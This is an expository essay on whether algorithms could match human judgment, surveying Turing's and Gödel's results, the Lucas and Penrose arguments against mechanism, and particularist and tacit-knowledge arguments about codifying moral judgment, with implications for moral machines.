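# Can algorithms match human judgment? The arguments for a limit, and what a limit would mean for moral machines

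## Algorithms, rules and what it would mean to match human judgment

Whether an algorithm could match human judgment is a question in the philosophy of mind, mathematical logic and ethics. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without insight. Some philosophers, mathematicians and physicists hold that people grasp certain truths, or see what they should do in a situation, in a way that no such list could reproduce. Others hold that such intuition is itself computation that people cannot observe in themselves. The dispute also matters in practice because engineers now build moral machines, which are systems that take moral considerations into account when they decide or advise.

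In the seventeenth century Leibniz hoped to replace judgment with calculation. He wanted a method as mechanical as multiplication, so that people who disagreed could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he meant the method to cover ethics as well as metaphysics and physics. He made little progress. In the 1920s David Hilbert's group at Göttingen took up the narrower task of finding a procedure that decides, for any formula of a standard logic, whether it is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists. To prove this, they first had to define exactly what counts as a procedure, and most later arguments about the limits of machines start from their definition.

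### Algorithms and Turing machines

Logicians require four things of an algorithm, or "effective method". It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, and it produces its result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The truth-table test in elementary logic is a standard example. It determines whether a formula is true whatever the truth values of its parts, by listing every combination of true and false and checking each in turn. A formula with 3 variables needs 8 rows, but one with 30 needs more than a billion, so an algorithm can exist and still be useless in practice. A problem is intractable when every method for solving it needs time or memory that grows too fast for the method to be practical.

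The ban on insight applies only to the person who carries out the steps. Devising the steps may have taken a great deal of insight, and the definition doesn't limit how good the results can be.

"No insight" is still vague, and Turing (1936) replaced it with something exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing asked what such a person needs to do the work. His answer was a machine, now called the Turing machine, with a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or containing one symbol, and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its state and the symbol under the scanner determine what it does next: write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, change state. Turing's first example uses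 four states to print 0 1 0 1 without end, leaving a blank square after each digit. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

Turing then described a universal machine. A string of symbols on a tape can encode any Turing machine, since each is a finite table of such moves. The universal machine reads the string and does what the encoded machine would do. This is the principle of the stored program, which nearly all digital computers use. It also means that one program can be the input to another, and the proof about halting below depends on this.

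The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can do anything that an effective method can do. No proof of it is generally accepted. Turing did not think it could be proved mathematically, and he called all arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The logician Stephen Kleene later gave a different reason, that the idea of an effective method is vague and informal. The evidence for the thesis is still strong. Several logicians defined computation in quite different terms, and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Gödel, who had found Church's version thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis after seeing Turing's analysis.

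The thesis concerns only what a person can calculate by rote, though people often take it for something larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from the claim that no machine of any kind could compute more than a Turing machine. That larger claim is false if one ignores physics. A device that took half as long over each step as over the one before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first, and could then report facts that no Turing machine can compute. Whether the laws of nature permit any device with such powers is a separate question. The thesis also doesn't cover people who are using insight, because the definition of an effective method excludes it. Gödel, who praised Turing's analysis, objected that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". So the thesis alone cannot settle whether human thought as a whole is computation.

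### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Writers commonly credit it to Turing, but Martin Davis formulated it in the 1950s. A method for solving it would also settle some hard mathematical problems. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and a whole number *n* of 3 or more such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and stops if it finds them. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that this program never stops. Andrew Wiles did not prove it until 1994, but a halting test would have settled it mechanically.

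No algorithm solves the halting problem in all cases. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give the usual short proof. Suppose an algorithm A could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then use A to build a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs A to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. If A outputs yes, D loops forever; if A outputs no, D halts. Now suppose D receives its own text. If D halts, A must have output no, and if D runs forever, A must have output yes. A is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.

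The result allows a halting test to be right on infinitely many cases, such as programs without loops or backward jumps, which always stop. But any halting test also gives a wrong answer, or none, on infinitely many others. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never halt. Undecidability applies to the whole infinite class of questions. For one particular program and input, an algorithm that gives the right answer always exists, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which of the two it is.

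Whether a program with bounded memory will ever stop is decidable in principle. Turing defined a machine's "complete configuration" as its state, the position of its scanner and every symbol on its tape. Suppose the machine has *m* states, *k* possible symbols and only *n* squares, and takes in nothing new from outside while it runs. Then it has at most *m* × *n* × *kⁿ* complete configurations. Each configuration determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier one will repeat the same sequence for ever. If it is still running after more moves than there are configurations, it must have repeated one and will never stop. With 10 states, 2 symbols and 20 squares, the limit is about 210 million moves, which a laptop can run quickly. With 1,000 squares, the limit has more than 300 digits. Every physical computer has bounded memory, so the halting theorem concerns an idealisation.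 The theorem is still informative because this test would take far too long to use on a real computer.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Five years before Turing's paper, Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough that a machine could check any alleged proof and, given time, list all the theorems. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves the statement or its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement than consistency.

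By the first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The amount is small: seven basic axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets it out, begins by giving every formula and every proof a code number. A claim about what the system F can prove then becomes a claim about numbers, which F itself can express. Gödel found a way to construct a sentence G for which F proves the following equivalence:

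G ↔ there is no number that codes a proof of G in F.

Suppose F proved G. Then some number would code the proof, and F could verify this by arithmetic, so F would prove that G is provable. By the equivalence, F would also prove the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. To show that F does not disprove G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a modified sentence for which he needed only consistency.

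Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of F and often describe it as true but unprovable. G amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of G in F, and it is true because no number does. This reasoning assumes that F is consistent. Someone who does not know this has shown only that G is true if F is consistent.

The second theorem is that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. In outline, F can reproduce the first half of the argument above, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it cannot do.

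Popular accounts tend to overstate both theorems. The unprovability they establish is always relative to a system. Anyone can add a system's Gödel sentence G as an axiom to get a larger system that proves G in one line, although the larger system then has a Gödel sentence of its own. Neither theorem therefore identifies a truth that nobody could ever prove. The theorems also don't apply to every body of mathematics. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication and Euclidean geometry in its standard logical form are both complete, and each has an algorithm that decides every statement.

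Turing's work and Gödel's are closely connected. Suppose a sound formal system could settle every statement of the form "program P halts on input x". A machine could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until either the statement or its negation appeared. No machine can solve the halting problem, so every such system must leave some of these statements unsettled. Machines can also be described as formal systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that a machine that produces statements of arithmetic has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and operations. If we write these down as axioms and rules of inference, the machine's output is the list of theorems. Philosophers can therefore use a theorem about formal systems to make an argument about machines, and then about minds.

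### Two senses of "rule"

Computers are commonly said to follow rules. A rule can be a principle that a person can state, understand and apply, such as "keep your promises" or "slow down before a turn", or a step that a machine executes, such as "multiply these two numbers and store the result". Philosophers who ask whether morality is codifiable are asking whether someone could write it down as principles that people could understand and use. The definition of an algorithm requires only executable steps. Rapaport's version, in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), uses "rule", "statement" and "instruction" interchangeably and requires only that whoever or whatever carries out each one can do so in a finite time and then go on to the next.

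In some programs, the instructions the computer executes are also rules that a person could give as reasons. The designers of an explicit-rule, or top-down, system write the rules it uses to make decisions. A program for sentencing offenders, for example, might contain the line "if the offender is under 18, halve the term", which a lawyer could read and object to. An artificial neural network is instead a learned, or bottom-up, system. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. When run on a digital computer, the network executes an exact instruction at every step, but no single weight or multiplication corresponds to a reason or concept that a person would cite to explain the verdict. This kind of computation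 is called sub-symbolic.

Taken literally, the pencil-and-paper condition means that a patient clerk with enough paper could work through a trained network by hand. Suppose the network judges whether a doctor should tell a frightened patient the whole truth. The clerk would do a vast number of multiplications and additions, all according to rule, and would reach the network's verdict without encountering any principle about honesty or fear.

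Rapaport gives the everyday example of turning left in a car. As an experienced driver, he did it without thinking, and thinking about it could spoil the turn. To teach his son, he had to observe what he did and put the steps into words: signal, slow down, turn, speed up. The son followed the list until he no longer needed it. Rapaport suggests that a neural network is probably the better model of the skill and an explicit program the better model of the lesson, but he insists that both are computation. He also reports a friend's point that an explicit program could, in principle, model tacit knowledge too.

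Much of the dispute over machine judgment comes from confusing two senses of "rule", an executable step and a principle that a person could state. One argument is that computers only follow rules, that good judgment does not consist in following rules, and that therefore no computer can have good judgment. The first premise is true of executable steps and the second is plausible for principles a person could state, but the conclusion does not follow if "rule" changes meaning between them. Repairing the argument would require showing that no sequence of executable steps, however long and however unlike a principle, could produce good judgment, which is a far bolder claim. The same confusion can occur in the other direction. Someone may reason that because the brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate step by step, moral judgment must come down to rules that a good enough philosopher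 could write out. But even if the simulation were possible, it might contain nothing that a philosopher would recognise as a rule.

Formal logic makes it easy to slide from one sense of "rule" to the other, because there the two coincide. The rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" is both a principle that students learn and a step that a machine executes. The formal system that corresponds to an arbitrary machine may not be so easy to understand. If a neural network produced statements of arithmetic, the "axioms" of its formal system would describe its weights and circuitry, and no mathematician would have chosen them.

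### What "matching" may mean

The claim that a machine matches human judgment may mean that it gives the same verdicts as people. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler use a similar notion in their paper on machine ethics. In their thought experiments, a robot behaves morally if it picks the better of two options, and they set aside whether it is free, intelligent or responsible. Their standard is the right answer, however, which may differ from a human verdict. They prove a limit on what algorithms can do but explicitly decline to claim that a person in the robot's place would do better. A fair comparison has to assess both algorithms and people. It also has to cover new cases, because a table of past verdicts would reproduce any finite record perfectly.

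A stricter demand is that the machine reach its verdicts by the same process as a person. Two programs may multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up a table, and someone who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart. Rapaport counts an aspect of cognition as computable once a program's inputs and outputs match a person's. He adds that cognitive psychology arose because researchers also wanted to know what happens between stimulus and response. A proof that no algorithm yields certain verdicts would also rule out an algorithmic process behind them, but matching the verdicts would not establish that the machine and the person use the same process.

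A moral agent answers for what it does, and people can reasonably blame or thank it. On Kant's view, this takes freedom to choose among several possibilities, which a fully determined device would lack. Agreeing with human verdicts is not enough to make something a moral agent, since a pocket calculator gets its sums right and earns no credit for them. Nor is agreement necessary, since people are moral agents even when their verdicts are terrible.

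Finally, a machine may match human judgment by being good enough to use. How good it must be depends on the job, how much harm mistakes would do and who would otherwise do the work. A system that sometimes makes mistakes may be worth using if the people it assists make them more often, or on different cases. Catastrophic failures may make a system unacceptable even if they are rare. Undecidability does not by itself settle whether a machine is good enough, because a method that fails on infinitely many possible inputs may never be given one of them in practice.

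### The positions in dispute

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that the mind is not a machine, because for any given machine, human mathematicians can see truths that it cannot prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that people may be inconsistent, may be unable to establish that they are consistent, or may run on a program too complicated for them to find its Gödel sentence. Some philosophers of skill deny that anyone could write expertise down as rules. Particularists make a related claim about ethics, that moral judgment does not depend on general principles because a feature that counts for one act may count against another. Those who offer neural networks as models of intuition answer that a system can compute its judgments without using rules that a person could state. Rapaport holds that cognition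 is probably computable, because no proof to the contrary is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. Englert and colleagues hold that some moral choices have a right answer that no algorithm can find in every case. Others hold that a moral machine could be useful whatever the theorems rule out, if it does well enough on the cases people bring to it.

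## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human insight is not computation

A machine that produces statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this link to argue against mechanism, the view that the mind is a kind of machine. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that any machine offered as a complete model of the mind will fail at something a person can do. Roger Penrose later recast this argument in terms of programs that never stop, then added another meant to close the gaps in it.

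### Lucas's argument

Lucas requires a machine to be definite, with a finite number of parts and a fixed stock of operations and assumptions. He allows it a randomising device, such as a counter of radioactive decays, as long as the device only chooses among valid operations. Chance can then affect which theorem the machine proves next without leading it to "prove" something false.

Suppose someone offers a machine M as a complete model of the mind. People can do arithmetic, so M must be able to do it too. The arithmetical statements that M can produce as true are exactly the theorems of some formal system F. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is not one of its theorems, so M cannot produce G as true. But a person who has followed Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. The person can do something that M cannot, so M is not a complete model of the mind.

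Lucas argues that the mind is different from any machine, not that it is better. He accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect, and he calls the question a machine cannot answer "rather niggling". He needs only one such failure, because mechanism is the view that the mind and some machine are the same. He also accepts that a machine could simulate any particular piece of human behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate all of it. Those two claims are compatible, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

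Turing had considered an argument of this kind in 1950 and replied that a person who defeats one machine has not defeated all machines at once, since another machine may answer the question correctly. Lucas thinks this irrelevant. He describes the dispute as a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. The mechanist may withdraw that machine and specify another, but must eventually settle on one, and that machine will have a Gödel sentence. In a later passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lucas calls his argument "a schema for constructing a disproof" of any mechanist theory, rather than a single knock-down proof.

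Lucas (2003) explains in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* that he used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's theorem about halting because Gödel's raises the question of truth. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but Lucas's argument depends on G being true as well as unprovable. If G were false, M would be right not to produce it.

### Why adding the sentence to the machine does not help

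Giving M the sentence G as an extra assumption lets it prove G, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding that sentence produces a third machine with a third Gödel sentence, and so on.

Constructing a Gödel sentence is a routine procedure, so a programmer could automate the repair. Lucas considers a machine with a "Gödelizing operator", which constructs the Gödel sentence of its current system, adds it as an axiom and repeats the process without end. Call the original system F₀ and its Gödel sentence G₀. Adding G₀ to F₀ gives F₁, whose Gödel sentence is G₁, and adding G₁ gives F₂. The machine can eventually produce every sentence in the infinite series G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on. But a finite rule generates all these axioms, so adding them all to F₀ gives one larger formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence outside the series. The programmer could add this sentence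 too and start a second infinite series, with the same outcome. Lucas argues that whatever rule the machine uses to extend itself, a mind that knows the rule can take it into account and find a Gödel sentence the machine cannot produce.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved statements as axioms, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas points out that this machine might adopt the negation of G. Since F does not prove G, adding the negation produces no contradiction, so the machine would never drop this false axiom. A machine with good rules for choosing axioms might avoid the mistake, but Lucas holds that Gödel's theorem would then apply to it again. A machine that chose at random would escape the theorem but would be a poor imitation of intelligence.

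Lucas attributes the difference between minds and machines to self-consciousness. A machine's Gödel sentence is in effect a question about what that machine can do. An engineer can add a part that examines the machine's operations, but the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A conscious being, in his view, can reflect on its own performance and criticise it without an extra part. He concedes that at this point his thesis becomes "more a matter of conceptual analysis" than of mathematics. The concession is important because Gödel's theorem sets a limit on M but is not about minds, so Lucas has to argue separately that a mind is free of the limit. A person can assert G only after establishing that F is consistent, and critics doubt that anyone could do this for a system as complicated as a human brain.

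### Penrose's argument from programs that never stop

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem from a lecture course at Cambridge in 1952–53. Penrose (1996) recalls in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that his view until then had been close to what people now call strong AI, and that the theorem alone changed his mind. He was impressed by the point, made in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (Penrose, 1996), that anyone who believes in a set of rules must also believe a statement that those rules cannot prove. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, for example, is a system of axioms on which mathematicians can base nearly all of their subject. Mathematicians who accept its theorems because they follow from the axioms are already relying on the system to be consistent. They therefore have just as much reason to accept the statement that it is consistent, which the system itself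 cannot prove.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose turned the point into an argument about computations. He numbers all the programs that take one whole number as input, and writes C_q(n) for the run of program q on input n. One such program might search for a whole number that is not the sum of n squares, counting 0 as a square. If n is 3, it stops at 7, but if n is 4, it never stops, because every whole number is the sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved. A mathematician who knows Lagrange's theorem knows that the search will never end, which nobody could find out by waiting.

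Now suppose that an algorithm A contains all the methods by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never stops. Given q and n, A looks for a way to show that C_q(n) never stops, and A halts if it finds one. If it finds none, it may run for ever. A must only be sound, which here means that whenever A(q,n) halts, C_q(n) really does run for ever. Penrose then reasons as follows:

1. Take the cases in which q and n are the same number. If A(n,n) halts, C_n(n) never halts.
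2. A(n,n) is a computation that depends on one number, n, so it must be somewhere on the list. Call its place k. For every n, A(n,n) is then the same computation as C_k(n).
3. Let n be k. A(k,k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
4. By step 1, if A(k,k) halts, C_k(k) never halts. But these are one computation, so if it halted it would never halt. It therefore never halts.
5. We now know that C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish this, because to do so A(k,k) would have to halt.

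The reasoning resembles the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, but Penrose requires only that A make no mistakes. A may leave any number of questions unanswered, while a solution to the halting problem must answer every question correctly. The argument also identifies the computation on which A fails, since anyone who has the full text of A can work out k and write down C_k(k).

Step 5 depends on our knowing that A is sound. If A could make mistakes, A(k,k) might halt when it should not, and we could not be sure that C_k(k) runs for ever. Penrose therefore concludes only that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to ascertain mathematical truth. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his review of the book. Under this conclusion, mathematicians could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound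 one that they cannot know to be sound.

Penrose grants that these are logical possibilities but does not find them plausible. Mathematicians believe they accept a proof because they see why it works, and he thinks it far more likely that they are right than that they are blindly following some unfathomable algorithm. He does not regard ordinary mistakes as an objection, because mathematicians can correct them and his argument is about what people could establish in principle.

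### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that Penrose considered its central new contribution. In 1996 he replied to nine commentaries on the book and complained that only Chalmers had taken notice of it. The argument does not require anyone to know beforehand that the system in question is sound. A mathematician is shown a formal system F and wonders whether it contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. Penrose abbreviates this hypothesis to "I am F". In his 1996 restatement, the mathematician reasons like this:

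1. Suppose that I am F. I need not know that this is true.
2. F is then sound, because its methods are the ones that I accept as proof.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". We are supposing that this assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F. If F contains all my methods of proof, F′ must be able to derive it as well.
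6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F.

Since F could be any system to which Gödel's procedure applies, Penrose concludes that no such system contains all of human mathematical reasoning.

The argument about A requires us to know that A is sound, but here the soundness of F follows from the supposition that I am F. Chalmers had stated the argument with the stronger premise "I know that I am F", which would show only that people could never discover which system they are. Penrose insists that "I am F" is enough. If he is right, there is no knowable system for people to discover, whatever evidence a brain scientist might produce.

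Critics concentrate on step 2. Chalmers and Daryl McCullough, another of the nine commentators, argue that any reasoner certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. If so, the contradiction in step 6 may come from that certainty and not from the supposition that I am F. Penrose answers by limiting the argument to P-sentences, his term for claims that a particular computation never halts. He imagines a reasoner that asserts exactly the true P-sentences and nothing else. No computer could do this, but the reasoner could believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because the statements his critics use to derive the contradiction are not P-sentences. This is a good answer to the charge that believing in one's own soundness always leads to contradiction. But Penrose's imagined reasoner is sound by definition, and human mathematicians have no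 such guarantee.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem. He presented it in a 1951 lecture at Brown University, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* lists as "Some Basic Theorems on the Foundations of Mathematics and Their Philosophical Implications". He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems, or both. Diophantine problems concern the whole-number solutions of equations.

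Suppose that some finite rule generates every axiom that human mathematicians could ever find evident. Everything that people could ever prove would then be the output of a single formal system. If that system is sound, it has a Gödel sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. A mathematician could normally settle the sentence by moving to a larger system, but here there are no further evident axioms to add, so the sentence is "absolutely" unsolvable, meaning that nobody could ever settle it. If instead no finite rule generates all the evident axioms, no machine can contain all of human mathematics.

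Lucas later argued that Gödel clearly thought there were no absolutely unsolvable problems, and so, like Lucas, must have believed that the mind surpasses any machine. But the theorem does not imply that the mind surpasses any machine. A mechanist can accept Gödel's reasoning and conclude that humans will never be able to solve some problems. Lucas and Penrose each try to rule out that conclusion, and both have to assume more about human reasoning than Gödel did.

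Penrose discusses a machine that Gödel could not rule out. It would generate exactly those P-sentences that people can in principle see to be true. Someone might find it by empirical investigation, but no human could see that it was sound. Penrose calls this machine very far-fetched, mainly because he cannot see how evolution could have built it into human brains, but he does not claim that it is logically impossible.

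### From arithmetic to judgment in general

An algorithm for all of human mathematics would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. Such questions played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors, so natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for answering them. Penrose infers that selection favoured a general ability to understand, which mathematicians now apply to abstract problems. Since he believes he has shown that mathematical understanding is not computation, he concludes that the general ability isn't either.

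In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose had described the ability still more broadly, taking the hallmark of consciousness to be the power to "divine (or intuit) truth from falsity (and beauty from ugliness!)". On this view, a mathematician who sees that an axiom is true and a critic who sees that a painting is beautiful are using the same capacity. The same could naturally be said of a friend who sees that a remark was cruel. Penrose looks for the physical basis of this capacity in the transition from quantum to large-scale events, perhaps inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in nerve cells. He acknowledges that no existing physical theory contains the uncomputable process he needs.

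Penrose also expects a computer's lack of understanding to show in its behaviour. The philosopher Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, questions this link to behaviour and leaves aside how people do mathematics. Everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program would produce exactly the same output. Penrose replies that a program with stored answers to every possible conversation would need exponentially more storage than the person, and that whoever wrote the answers would need understanding to get them right. This is a fair criticism of a table of stored answers, but a table is only the crudest program that would produce the right output, and Gödel's theorem does not exclude a compact program that does as well over a human lifetime.

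The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it looks, because it adds no independent evidence that human insight is uncomputable. Our ancestors didn't need set theory to survive, which is a reason to think that mathematical ability grew out of something more general. But a general ability to learn from experience would have been just as useful to them as an uncomputable one, and it might be computation. Penrose denies this because he thinks his Gödel argument covers learning systems too, so the case for an uncomputable general ability depends on that argument.

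Even if the Gödel argument succeeds and people have a single, uncomputable capacity for understanding, ethical judgment might be a part of that capacity that an algorithm could reproduce. An uncomputable whole can have computable parts. The halting problem, for example, is undecidable in general but easy for programs without loops. Penrose accepts that a computer could do much of what the brain does. In his 1996 reply, he writes that he has been able to argue for uncomputable ingredients only in understanding, and he describes their role in other aspects of consciousness as his opinion.

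His defence of the "I am F" argument makes it even harder to extend to ethics. To avoid contradiction, he limits the argument to P-sentences, such as "This program never stops", and he chose these partly because nearly all mathematicians agree that each of them is definitely true or false. Moral claims such as "You should have told her the truth" are not P-sentences, and many philosophers doubt that they are true or false in the same way. A moral version of the argument would need three things that neither Lucas nor Penrose supplies: a formal system of moral claims, a reason to believe that it is sound, and a particular moral truth that people can see and the system cannot prove.

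Lucas connects his argument with morality through freedom. He thinks it would be hard to regard people as autonomous moral agents if they were machines. He grants that many arguments against human freedom remain, but claims to have answered perhaps the most compelling one, the argument from mechanism. He does not claim that there are moral verdicts no algorithm could reach, or that people could never build something with a mind. If an artefact became so complex that nobody could predict its behaviour, even in principle, from its parts and their initial state, Lucas would say that its makers had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. A neural network on an ordinary digital computer would still be a machine in that sense, because its stored values and input determine every step, even if its designers cannot foresee what it will do.

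Good moral judgment and Gödel's reasoning both go beyond a set of rules, but in different ways. Suppose that a hospital ward closes to visitors at eight, and a nurse lets a dying man's daughter stay later. The nurse sees something that the rule does not cover, much as the mathematician sees a truth that the axioms do not prove. But the mathematician has to trust the axioms completely, because the Gödel sentence is true only if they are consistent, whereas the nurse decides that the rule should not apply tonight. Gödel's theorem does not explain how people recognise such exceptions, so anyone who thinks that a machine could not recognise them needs a different argument.

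## The argument that skill and moral judgment cannot be written down as rules

A second argument for a limit on machines does not rely on a theorem. It starts from cases like that of a nurse who sees that the rule on visiting hours should not apply tonight and lets a dying man's daughter stay. Its defenders hold that people who are good at something difficult, including treating others well, know more than anyone could put into principles. Some of them conclude that no machine could do what such people do. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a program's steps need not be principles that anyone could state.

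### Applying a rule takes judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls Aristotle the "forefather" of the view that ethics does not rest on principles. He warned against looking for more exactness in ethics than the subject allows, and thought moral generalisations were true only for the most part. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls the ability to see what to do in a particular situation *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He observes that young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to gain. A law is general and its author cannot foresee everything, so a good judge sometimes has to correct it. Aristotle compares such corrections to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

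People can add missing exceptions to a rule, but only the ones they think of. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who prepared her three young sons for a dinner party by forbidding them to enter the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. The boys ate the daisies on the dining table, which she had not thought to forbid.

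Even a complete list would need someone to apply it. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that nurses may extend visiting hours in exceptional circumstances. The nurse now has to judge which circumstances are exceptional. If the managers explain that a patient's imminent death is exceptional, she has to judge whether this death is imminent, and a definition of "imminent" would contain further words for her to apply. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that any rule for applying rules would itself take judgment to apply. He concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught.

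Wittgenstein found the same regress in arithmetic. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" and infinitely many other rules. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it. People acquire this grasp through training and show it in what they go on to do.

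Seo and Thorson argue that the regress does not stop if we write the rule as a computer program and define the correct answer as whatever the program prints. Writing the program means following the rules of a programming language, so the same problem returns. Computers also break down and programs contain bugs, and we then say the output is wrong, so the output cannot be what makes an answer right. They distinguish behaviour that is merely rule-governed, such as the fall of a rock, from rule-following, in which mistakes are possible and a community of speakers settles what counts as a mistake.

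The regress is a serious problem for the idea that people understand rules by consulting further rules, but much less of one for machines. A pocket calculator can add 2 without interpreting the instruction, because its circuits move from one state to the next and produce the results people count as correct. If the regress prevented machines from judging, it would also prevent them from adding.

Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is computation, and they think the difficulty of writing it down as rules is practical. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five missiles on their way from the United States. His orders were to pass any such report to his superiors. Petrov doubted that a real signal could have cleared 28 or 29 security checks so quickly, and he had heard nothing from the radar operators,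 so he reported a malfunction. Seo and Thorson think some set of rules must exist that would have reproduced his decision, but they ask how a programmer could have identified it beforehand.

### Tacit knowledge and the growth of skill

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most of us can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on to do so. We rely on the details of a face but attend to the face as a whole. Similarly, a pianist relies on her finger movements but attends to the music, and she may have to stop playing if she shifts her attention to her fingers.

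Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out a rule that cyclists follow: at a given angle of imbalance, they steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright. The example is good evidence that a skill need not consist in knowing principles, but poor evidence that a machine could not have the skill, since the rule exists and is exact enough for an engineer to use.

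The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician, described how such skills develop in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). They distinguish five stages, which are easy to follow in someone learning to drive:

1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can identify without experience, such as changing gear at a certain reading on the speedometer.
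2. An advanced beginner also uses signs that only experience teaches, such as the sound of an engine that is straining.
3. A competent driver has too many rules and signs to attend to, so she chooses a goal, such as arriving quickly, and lets it decide what matters. She feels responsible for how things turn out, because the choice was hers.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still works out what to do about it.
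5. An expert has eased off the accelerator before thinking about it.

On this account, learners rely on rules at first and stop using them as they gain skill. An engineer who interviews experts to program their rules into a computer will mostly collect rules the experts remember from their own training but no longer use. The Dreyfuses therefore expected systems built on explicit rules to reach competence at best.

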